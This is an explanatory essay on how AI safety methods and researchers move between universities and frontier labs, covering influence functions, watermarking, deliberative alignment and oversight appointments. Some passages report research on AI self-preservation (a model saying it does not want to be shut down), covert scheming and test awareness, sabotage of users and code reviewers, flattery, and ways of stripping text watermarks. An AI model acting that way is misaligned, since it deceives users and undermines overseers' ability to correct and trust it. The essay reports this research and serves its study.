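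Kim, Lee and Marschke (2005), in *The Influence of University Research on Industrial Innovation*, used patent records to follow individual inventors. They counted inventors as having university research experience if they had been named on a university-owned patent, and used advanced degrees as another sign of exposure to university research. Companies' use of inventors with such experience rose steadily between 1985 and 1997, and the firms that employed them were more likely to cite university patents. Kim and colleagues infer that the experience helps a firm draw on academic research. But firms that already want university science could also be more likely to hire people who know it.

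Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with part of that problem by comparing the same firm before and after it hired someone. They studied inventors who moved between companies, not from universities, and counted how often the new employer's patents cited the patents each inventor had obtained before moving. They paired each of the inventor's patents with a similar one by someone else, to allow for general changes in how much the firm cited that kind of work. The pairing mattered because employers had already cited their future recruits more than comparable inventors before hiring them.

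Singh and Agrawal found that the new employer's use of a recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219% after the move. An earlier version of their study, a 2010 working paper, put the increase at 202%, from a very low base. The employer cited each patent 0.014 times a year before the move (about once in 70 years) and 0.04 times a year afterwards (about once in 25 years).

Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. The working paper attributes only a third of the increase to colleagues who had not collaborated with the recruit, which leaves roughly a fifth to the recruit's collaborators. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as others learned, but it hardly did. So the engineers in the invented example, who no longer need the newcomer after some months, may be the exception. In many firms, the knowledge seems to stay with the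 recruit and a few close colleagues, and these firms would lose much of it if the recruit left.

Singh and Agrawal caution that their method cannot fully establish cause. A firm may hire someone because it has already decided to move into their field, and it would then have cited that person's earlier inventions more even without the hire.

A firm may learn fewer new things from people it already knows. Tandon, Ertug and Carnabuci argue that when a recruit has many past collaborators at the hiring firm, the firm focuses on the part of the recruit's knowledge that it already understands. If so, a lab would learn more from a stranger than from a professor who has written papers with its staff for years. But the stranger is also harder to assess and, as the sapphire case suggests, harder to trust.

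### Why surveys and econometric studies disagree

Managers rank papers near the top for usefulness, but Arora and colleagues find that more papers make little difference. These findings are largely compatible because managers are rating how useful papers are overall, while econometric studies estimate the effect of adding more. A company whose researchers already have more papers than they can read might value them greatly and still gain nothing from another thousand, but it would gain from another person able to use them.

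The two kinds of study also attribute the same event to different causes. When a company hires a new PhD who applies a method from the literature, a manager answering a survey may well credit the paper. The patent data credits people, because the increase appears when the supply of PhDs rises. Kim and colleagues found that firms with university-trained inventors cite more university patents, which suggests that new hires often apply university research in this way.

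Surveys are likely to understate what people learn from each other, because a habit picked up by watching a colleague has no title to remember it by, as a paper does. Collins objected to questionnaires on these grounds in *The TEA Set*, and quoted a theoretical physicist who had noticed that many people forget within six months who gave them an idea.

Patent data miss much useful knowledge. Nelson cites research showing that patent examiners, not inventors, may add up to 40% of the citations in a patent. Nelson also cites a French survey in which citations were a poor guide to what firms had learned by hiring. At MIT, the firms that cited the professors' papers were mostly different from those that cited their patents. A safety method that a company keeps inside its training process might never appear in a patent.

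### Preprints, open code and secret training

None of these studies covers a frontier lab, and AI differs from laser building and from manufacturing in ways that favour both answers.

Papers spread results faster than hiring does, because AI researchers commonly post preprints before peer review and every lab can read them at once. By contrast, the first journal article on the TEA laser appeared more than two years after the laser first worked, because the Canadian laboratory had to keep it secret until 1970. Faster publication alone would not have helped the British builders, though, since they had preprints too.

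Published code makes more difference because it records what the author did, whether or not the author knew that it mattered. It can also be copied exactly, whereas one builder's laser always differs slightly from another's. Code for the laser, had it existed, would have specified the length of the lead. Collins lists this kind of ready-made packaging as one way a difficult procedure becomes routine. However, released code rarely includes failed attempts, and authors usually write it for the small models they can afford to train.

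Companies that already employ researchers also need less help with a paper. Arora and colleagues note that large American firms have generally retreated from basic research, but that AI is an exception. The share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning that came from companies rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. Collins found that laboratories with more relevant expertise needed fewer visits to learn to build the laser. A lab with several specialists in adversarial attacks may need only the paper and an afternoon with the code.

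AI companies treat how their largest models behave in training as a trade secret, which gives them a reason to hire researchers. This reason did not arise with the laser, because the source laboratory had the working device and the learners came to it. In AI, the professor knows the method and the company knows the models. An author outside the company cannot adapt the method to a model that nobody may describe to them, and engineers who call for advice cannot explain exactly what went wrong. If the author joins the company, they can all talk freely. The same secrecy may make a recruit's know-how less useful on arrival than it was at the university, because some of it applies only to small models.

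The difficulty of telling whether a method works may matter most for safety. Collins told Physics Today that when he moved from studying lasers to studying gravitational-wave detectors, he could no longer identify which laboratories had succeeded, because the physicists disagreed about what a working detector should show. Some safety methods are like lasers in that their success is easier to check. A lab can test a defence against adversarial attacks by writing new attacks, and if the defence holds, it hardly matters who proposed it. Interpretability is more like the detectors. If a researcher claims to have found the part of a model that produces deceptive answers, the lab has no agreed way to test the claim. It then has to rely more on its opinion of the researcher, which it can form much better by working with them than by reading their papers.

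## Professors who take roles at frontier labs

Only some professors who take roles at frontier labs bring a technique with them. A professor who joins to run a team contributes judgement, contacts and a reputation that attracts applicants, but the team's work may draw little on the professor's papers. Among the well-documented cases, Roger Grosse, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, comes closest to bringing a method into a company. He joined Anthropic's research staff while keeping his Toronto post, and in 2023 the company published a study that relied on mathematics he had helped develop eight years earlier.

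### Grosse and influence functions

The study is about which texts in a model's training data led it to give a particular answer. The direct way to find out is to remove one text, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can do this for every text in a large model's training data, because each training run costs millions of dollars and the data contain billions of texts. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining the model. Statisticians devised them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

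The influence of a training text z on an answer is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L(z, θ) is the loss, which is high when the model predicts the text z badly. f(θ) is the quantity the researcher chooses to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer in question. ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how much a quantity would change if each parameter rose slightly. H, the Hessian, is a table of the loss's curvature, averaged over all the training data.

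From right to left, ∇L is the push that the text gives to each parameter, H⁻¹ (the inverse of the curvature table) turns that push into a movement, and ∇f turns the movement into a change in the answer. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, so one more text hardly shifts them. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

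Suppose a model has one parameter and always predicts that number. It trains on 100 numbers that average 10, and its loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is 10 and the curvature is 1. Adding the number 30 to the data gives a gradient of 10 − 30 = −20, so the influence on the prediction is 20. One extra item among 100 has a weight of 1/100, so the formula gives a rise of 0.2, to 10.2. Retraining on all 101 numbers gives 10.198.

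For a large model, the obstacle is computing H⁻¹, the inverse of the model's curvature table. A model with 52 billion parameters has a curvature table with 52 billion rows and columns, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store it, let alone invert it. Earlier researchers avoided writing out the table by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient in many small steps, but they had to repeat those steps for every answer they wanted to explain.

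Martens and Grosse (2015) had worked on the same table for another purpose. Their *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* introduced K-FAC, which uses curvature to train networks in fewer steps. A layer of a network multiplies its incoming numbers by a table of weights. The gradient for each weight is one incoming number times one error signal from the layer's output, so the curvature for a pair of weights is the average of a product of two incoming numbers and two error signals. K-FAC treats the incoming numbers as independent of the error signals, so this average becomes the product of two averages, and the layer's huge curvature table splits into two small ones. Inverting the small tables separately gives the inverse of the large one.

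A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and its full curvature table has about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC's two small tables have 32 million entries in total, about eight million times fewer. K-FAC also ignores curvature between different layers. EK-FAC, a later refinement from another group, keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures again how strongly the loss curves along each one.

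*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues, 2023) used EK-FAC to estimate influence functions for Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In tests on smaller networks, the EK-FAC estimates were about as accurate as those from the older step-by-step method and took far less computing. Juhan Bae and Cem Anil were Grosse's doctoral students at Toronto, so some of the group's experience came with him to Anthropic.

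Grosse and colleagues then looked up the most influential texts for a range of answers. In one case, a model playing an AI assistant said that it did not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts mostly shared words with the exchange. For the largest, they included science fiction in which an AI behaves like a person and wants to survive. This suggests that the model was imitating a familiar character, though the behaviour could still be harmful in a model that can act.

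The larger models also drew on more abstract connections in other cases. English texts had little influence on the smallest model's answers to the same questions in Korean or Turkish, but their influence grew with model size. Influence was spread over many texts, so the models rarely copied an answer from just a few. The researchers were surprised that a text naming two things in one order had considerable influence on a question that used the same order, but almost none when they reversed the order. Other researchers independently showed the same year that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer questions about B.

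The study has limits that matter for safety. It examined models before their training as assistants, counted influence only through some of their layers, and could search only part of the training data. Bae, Ng and colleagues at Toronto had also shown, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), that the formula does not really predict the result of retraining a neural network. It is closer to what would happen if the finished model learned a little more from one text while a penalty kept its other predictions from changing much.

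Since 2025, both companies and universities have developed the method. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, the larger with 35 billion parameters, and searched five million documents. The influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions. They seldom contained the answers to mathematical questions, but showed how to solve similar problems. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues including Grosse, returns to the step-by-step calculation and uses EK-FAC to find a good starting direction, which gives a more accurate answer in fewer steps. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), also co-written by Grosse, deals with the randomness of training, which produces a different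 model each time even on the same data. It defines influence as a change in the whole range of models that training might produce.

This history partly supports the claim that methods travel with people. K-FAC had been public since 2015, but no lab had used it to trace a large model's answers to its training data until Grosse, its co-author, arrived with his students and gained access to the company's models. However, they got EK-FAC from a paper by other researchers, and the work on Cohere's models did not require Grosse to be on staff. Without him, the first large test would probably still have happened, but later.

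### Aaronson and the text watermark

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, joined OpenAI in mid-2022 without a safety method to bring with him. He planned to take a year's leave but stayed for two, and spent much of the time on a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would let a detector recognize text from OpenAI's models. He drew on cryptography, where a sequence can look random to everyone except the holder of a secret key.

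A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme, which he described in a public lecture in November 2022, changes only the source of the randomness. A function takes the secret key and the last few tokens and gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for it.

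Suppose the model has reached the gap in "a very … house", with three candidates:

| Candidate | Probability p | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| large | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| huge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The software writes "large", although "big" was more probable. The secret numbers depend on the key and the preceding words, and over all possible secret numbers "large" is chosen exactly 30% of the time, as it would be without the watermark. A reader without the key therefore sees no change in how the model writes.

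The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the user's request. It recalculates r for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). "Large" contributes ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, while "big" would have contributed 0.9. Human writers don't know the secret numbers, so the tokens in their text score 1 on average. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favours tokens with a high r. If every choice were an even split between two words, watermarked tokens would average 1.5. Over 400 tokens, human text would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20, and watermarked text would score about 600, ten standard deviations higher.

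The signal is weaker when few tokens are plausible. When only one is, the software picks it whatever its r, and the average score is 1, as in human text. Short factual answers and passages the model recites from memory are therefore hard to mark. Users can also remove the signal by asking another model to rephrase the text, as Aaronson acknowledged in his lecture.

OpenAI built a working watermarking tool to detect ChatGPT's text but did not release it. Seetharaman and Barnum (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* that the tool had been ready for about a year and that, according to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective on long enough text. In a survey for the company, nearly a third of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI gave other reasons in an August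 2024 update to its post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. The watermark survived local paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by running the text through a translation program or another model, or by asking for a special character between words and then deleting it. The company also worried that a detector would stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

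These reasons are compatible, but the survey result explains more. A watermark that careful cheats can remove would still catch careless ones, so its weakness alone is a poor reason to drop it. But a company that expects to lose customers to rivals that don't watermark their text has a strong reason to wait until those rivals must use watermarks too.

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a separate scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list, then slightly raises the probability of every green token before the model chooses. A detector counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five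 standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one changes the model's probabilities, and strengthening the signal lowers the quality of the text.

Google deployed a third scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) call the method tournament sampling in their *Nature* paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a function of the secret key and the recent text gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token, so tokens in watermarked text score 1 more often than chance would produce. A tournament of 30 rounds would need about a billion candidates, so Google's software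 calculates the resulting probabilities directly.

Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses, and users rated marked and unmarked answers almost identically. Google's paper compares SynthID-Text with Aaronson's method, which it calls Gumbel sampling, and finds that SynthID-Text is easier to detect when neither method distorts the text. Aaronson had published his method only in a lecture and slides, which were enough for a competitor to rebuild it and try to improve on it.

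| Scheme | Origin | How it marks a choice | Does it alter the model's probabilities? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | Professor on leave at OpenAI | Highest r^(1/p) wins | No, averaged over the secret numbers | Built and not released |
| Green and red lists | University of Maryland | Green tokens become more likely | Yes | Published with code |
| SynthID-Text | Google DeepMind staff | Tournament between candidates | No, in the version that Gemini uses | In Gemini, and public since 2024 |

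Hiring the watermark's inventor did not lead OpenAI to deploy it. The company had a working tool and the models to run it on, but its managers decided against deploying it for commercial reasons. Google used a scheme from its own employees and could offer it to users without asking whether they wanted a watermark.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) shows that no watermark can survive an attacker who can make small random changes to a text and tell whether one version is as good as another. The attacker replaces a few words at a time, keeping each change that does no harm, until the text has lost its connection with the secret key but is still about as good as it was. One of the paper's co-authors, Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI shortly afterwards.

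### Barak and deliberative alignment

Barak went on leave from Harvard to OpenAI in January 2024. At the end of that year he co-authored *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to follow safety rules. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods, the model never sees the developer's written rules and has to infer them from the ratings. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The procedure has four steps:

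1. The developers start with a reasoning model that has had training in being helpful but none in safety.
2. They give it a set of requests, each with the relevant section of the safety rules in the prompt, and collect chains of thought that cite the rules along with the answers that follow.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, grades these examples. The developers keep the best, delete the rules from the prompts and train the first model on what is left. It learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
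4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grading model with access to the rules rewards good answers. It does not see the chain of thought, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good and hides its real purpose.

Guan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments on a website without the police being able to trace them. In its chain of thought, the trained model decodes the message, recognizes it as a request for help avoiding law enforcement and recalls the rule on such requests. It then refuses.

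OpenAI reported that the method made its o1 model better at refusing harmful requests and also less likely to refuse harmless ones, although training for one usually makes the other worse. Models whose safety training included only ordinary English requests also resisted attacks in other languages and in encoded text. Training a model on the rules worked better than putting them in its prompt. All of these results are OpenAI's own, and outsiders could not repeat them because the o-series models were not open.

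Barak also co-authored a tougher test, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, trained two models on written principles against covert actions, such as hiding information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests unlike the training, the share of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their chains of thought that someone might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduces covert behaviour, so part of the fall may come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

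The method has little traceable connection to Barak's university work on cryptography and the theory of computation. OpenAI gained a senior researcher with a theorist's training, but he is one of more than a dozen authors, neither first nor last, and the author list doesn't show what he contributed. If anything, knowledge has since moved from OpenAI to the university. In autumn 2025, while working at OpenAI, Barak taught a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard that covered these methods, which he had helped to build.

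### Madry, Dragan and Bowman

Labs also hired professors to run safety teams, and there the link between earlier research and later work is looser. Aleksander Madry of MIT was already a leading figure in adversarial robustness, the study of models that keep working when someone tampers with their inputs. With four colleagues, he wrote *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which states the goal of training as

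minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attacker changes an image x by a small amount δ to maximize the loss, and training adjusts the network's parameters to keep even this worst-case loss low. To find δ, the method repeatedly moves the image a little in the direction that increases the loss, pulling it back if it leaves the permitted range. On a standard set of small photographs, a network trained this way recognized about 87% of unaltered images and about 46% of attacked ones, while an ordinary network recognizes almost no attacked images.

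Madry went on leave from MIT to OpenAI in 2023 and became head of its new Preparedness team, which assesses whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, under which it rated models low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one that remained critical. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium under the framework because of the model's rating in persuasion.

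Like Madry's research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on the worst case rather than the average. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because anyone who writes rules about catastrophes has to think about worst cases. In July 2024, about a year after Madry arrived, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning and put others in charge of the Preparedness team. The framework remained in force.

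Anca Dragan of Berkeley became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in early 2024, on leave from the university. Her academic work concerned robots that have to infer what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), she, Hadfield-Menell and others observed that a designer's stated goal works in the situations the designer had in mind but may go wrong elsewhere. For example, a robot told to prefer dirt paths to grass might walk through lava, which the designer never considered, if it takes the goal literally. Their method has the robot treat the stated goal as evidence of what the designer meant. The robot is then unsure about lava and, if it is cautious, avoids it.

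The same concern applies to a chatbot that learns to please its raters, but DeepMind has published no method for Gemini that comes directly from this paper. The work it published under Dragan's name was on policy and strategy. In May 2024 she co-wrote the announcement of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which DeepMind will add protections. She also contributed to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long plan for research into misuse and misalignment. She had joined DeepMind only recently when the framework came out, so colleagues must have done much of the preparation.

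爱范儿 reports that she moved because she wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier models needs. Universities lack these resources. The commentary gives no source for her reasons, but they fit what other professors say.

Sam Bowman of New York University took some of his own research questions to Anthropic. His group had built widely used tests of language understanding, including QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long stories and articles. In 2022 he began working at Anthropic on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers questions they could not answer reliably on their own, including some from QuALITY with too little time to read the text. The volunteers could discuss each question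 with a model that was often wrong. They did better than the model alone and better than people without it, evidence that a person can get useful help from an unreliable system.

Bowman has remained at Anthropic on leave and leads safety research there. In the summer of 2025 he led Anthropic's side of an exchange in which it and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users. Bowman's NYU group designed tests that other people would trust, and this exchange is probably the clearest case of a leader's academic skill carrying over into a lab's work, though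 the tests themselves were new.

### Leave, part-time posts and returns

These professors all kept their university posts when they joined, which makes it hard to predict how long such moves will last. Aaronson planned to stay one year and stayed two, while Bowman has been away from New York University for about four.

Aaronson returned to teaching and quantum computing in Texas in 2024. David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, came back the same year from an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he had led a team that designed alignment tests. He was already well known for work on neural networks that model continuous change, but he did not bring that work to the company. His team produced *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a model could secretly work against its users. In one experiment, volunteers made a business decision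 with help from a model that had secret instructions to steer them towards the wrong choice. In another, the model had to slip bugs into code without a reviewer noticing. Anthropic concluded that light safeguards were enough for the models of the time, but that more capable models would need more realistic tests.

Back in Toronto, Duvenaud turned to a question that a company has less reason to fund. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if each AI system did what its owner wanted. Governments and firms consider people's interests partly because they need their labour, and they would need it less as AI did more of the work. Duvenaud is a rare example of a professor who returned from a lab and used the university's freedom to publish a concern about the whole industry.

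According to 张, Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley says that, at its best, this arrangement lets academics go to companies, learn from systems they could not build themselves, and bring what they learned back to the classroom. Duvenaud's return and Barak's course fit that description. Gonzalez doubts that the arrangement will last, and the prominent returns so far date from 2024. A separate objection to dual affiliation is that a professor may not be able to judge a company fairly while working for it.

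### Recruits of 2026

The best-known academic to announce a move into lab safety work in 2026 was Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. He won the Fields Medal in July and told a press conference that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the university, but Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026) said that he was going on leave. Press lists of departures often don't distinguish between the two, though a university has more hope of getting a professor back from leave.

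Tsimerman had already written a paper on the dangers of AI with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of most or all people. Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that the best place to work on the problem was inside a machine-learning lab.

According to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), he complained that developers ask a model to behave, check whether it does, and stop there if it behaves for long enough. He wanted strictly controlled tests in which the model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds, but admitted that this was much easier to say than to do. Globes adds that he hoped to bring in formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof, with every step open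 to checking, to establish that a system meets its specification. The idea came from his own discipline, and he did not yet have a working method.

In September he and Critch instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview with him for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Jackson reports that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, with a first $10 million from the American funder Coefficient Giving. It will work with OpenAI and other labs, and its first research semester begins in January. Tsimerman is its scientific director. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will skip academic peer review to publish quickly.

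An outside institute can serve several labs and publish its findings, which an OpenAI employee may not be free to do. But it lacks the daily access to unreleased models that had attracted him to a lab. If its proofs turn out to need details that companies keep secret, some of its theorists may take lab jobs.

Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, Meta's two July recruits, also have backgrounds in testing models for safety, and both had helped found companies. Their work at Meta is too recent to have produced public results.

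In the autumn, Anthropic announced a more general route for professors, a residency of six weeks, three months or six months in safety research (Anthropic, 2026). It is open to professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers, and does not require experience in machine learning. Applications close on 22 November. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which comes to at least about $40,000 for six weeks and up to $250,000 for six months. Residents also get a mentor, access to frontier models and a budget for computing.

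Anthropic's reason for recruiting them is close to the argument about tacit knowledge. It says that as models improve, the most important ability in AI research is framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people from other fields often have this ability already. Yet the residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so they learn the company's questions first, and their own judgement can count for more only if they stay. Anthropic says it wants every resident to be ready to continue in AI research full-time, at the company or elsewhere, so it does not intend professors to return to teaching in their old fields.

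### Academics on oversight bodies

Some experts join a lab to supervise it, as Paul Christiano did when OpenAI added him to its oversight on 9 September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, his career includes a government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, when he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He has a doctorate from Berkeley but has made his career outside universities.

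Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes Christiano's appointment as a seat on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation. But according to the foundation, he joins its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI appointed him, it described his research as covering safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers.

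In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he does not think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and cautions that these figures are his beliefs and do not come from a model. He also asks the rest of the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, not by the presence of people like him.

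Christiano keeps his government post as a senior technical adviser but will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from every model evaluation, including those of other companies' models. The government will therefore lose his help in evaluating frontier models, which had been part of his work at the centre, while he serves as an overseer for OpenAI.

In October, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and astronomer, joined Anthropic's equivalent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on the risks of AI. He remains on the Harvard faculty. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI until shortly before he joined, and had helped it get access to models including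 Anthropic's Claude. He oversees the company and brings it no safety method.

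## Doctoral students who join lab safety teams

Many more doctoral students than professors move from universities to AI companies, and the students have usually run the experiments behind a method themselves. Roughly 70% of new AI PhDs now take a first job in industry. A small share of them join safety teams at frontier labs, and a few have changed how a company trains its models within a year or two of leaving university.

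### From a thesis topic to a lab paper

A student first settles on a thesis topic with a supervisor, usually a question that a small or freely downloadable model can answer.

An internship or fellowship then places the student with a company's researchers for a few months. The student's research question may change, because the company proposes the projects. At Anthropic, for instance, mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and develop it with them. The pay is also attractive. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports a rate that would come to about $200,000 over a full year, five times the roughly $40,000 that Sternlicht gives as a typical doctoral stipend.

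A student may get a job offer before finishing the thesis. The chair of computer science at the University of Chicago told Sternlicht about a star student who dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. The chair saw no reason to make students continue once they could get the job they wanted.

In 2024, the training nonprofit MATS interviewed 31 people in the field about whom employers want to hire. It concluded that the labs' safety teams most want "iterators", people who run one experiment after another and improve a method quickly. A doctorate in machine learning gives students good practice at this.

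The student completes the move to a lab by writing a first paper there, which is often their first chance to test a question on a model that is too large or too secret for a university to study.

Ethan Perez followed this path. As a doctoral student at New York University, he worked at DeepMind on ways to find a chatbot's faults without human testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to flag harmful answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

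Perez finished his doctorate and joined Anthropic. That December, Perez, Ringer and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which models wrote 154 sets of test questions. Human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the models' labels for which answers showed the behaviour being tested. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, and more reinforcement learning from human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

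The idea of using one model to test another reached Anthropic within a year, when the student who had worked on it at DeepMind joined the lab. Anthropic could have read about the method in the DeepMind paper, but the student had already made it work on a very large model.

### Where fellows go

The training programmes publish figures on where their participants end up. MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024 and has since published newer totals, and Anthropic reports on its own fellows. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is an outside count based on the LinkedIn profiles of former fellows from MATS and eight other fellowships.

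| Programme | Who counted | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | MATS, 2024 | 72 replies, 46% of alumni | 49% working or interning on alignment or control, 29% researching alignment independently, 1.4% on making models more capable |
| MATS, all cohorts | MATS, for its summer 2026 intake | 446 fellows | About 80% of alumni in AI safety or security, about 10% had co-founded safety startups |
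| Nine fellowships | Clay | 647 profiles | About 80% in AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published, and over 35% from past cohorts joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety |

The MATS survey is the most detailed, but more than half the alumni did not reply, and people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it. If all the non-respondents had left, the share still in alignment would be about 36% instead of 78%. The true figure probably lies between the two. Clay's 80% gives only limited support to MATS's 80%, because a third of Clay's profiles are of MATS alumni. Clay also judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the result directional.

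None of these counts shows how many MATS alumni work on the labs' safety teams. In the 2024 survey, those alumni generally put themselves under alignment, the same category as staff of nonprofits and universities. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Three early MATS alumni reported working on capabilities, and MATS lists two of them as working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

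Many of these people never did a doctorate. Only 20% of the MATS respondents had a PhD, and Anthropic does not require its fellows to have one. The fellowships therefore both recruit from doctoral programmes and compete with them. One MATS respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and another said that taking time away for unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

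Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that a fellowship can lead to hiring. Its programme started in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people. In a later job advertisement for someone to run it, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar schemes had recently led to most of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires.

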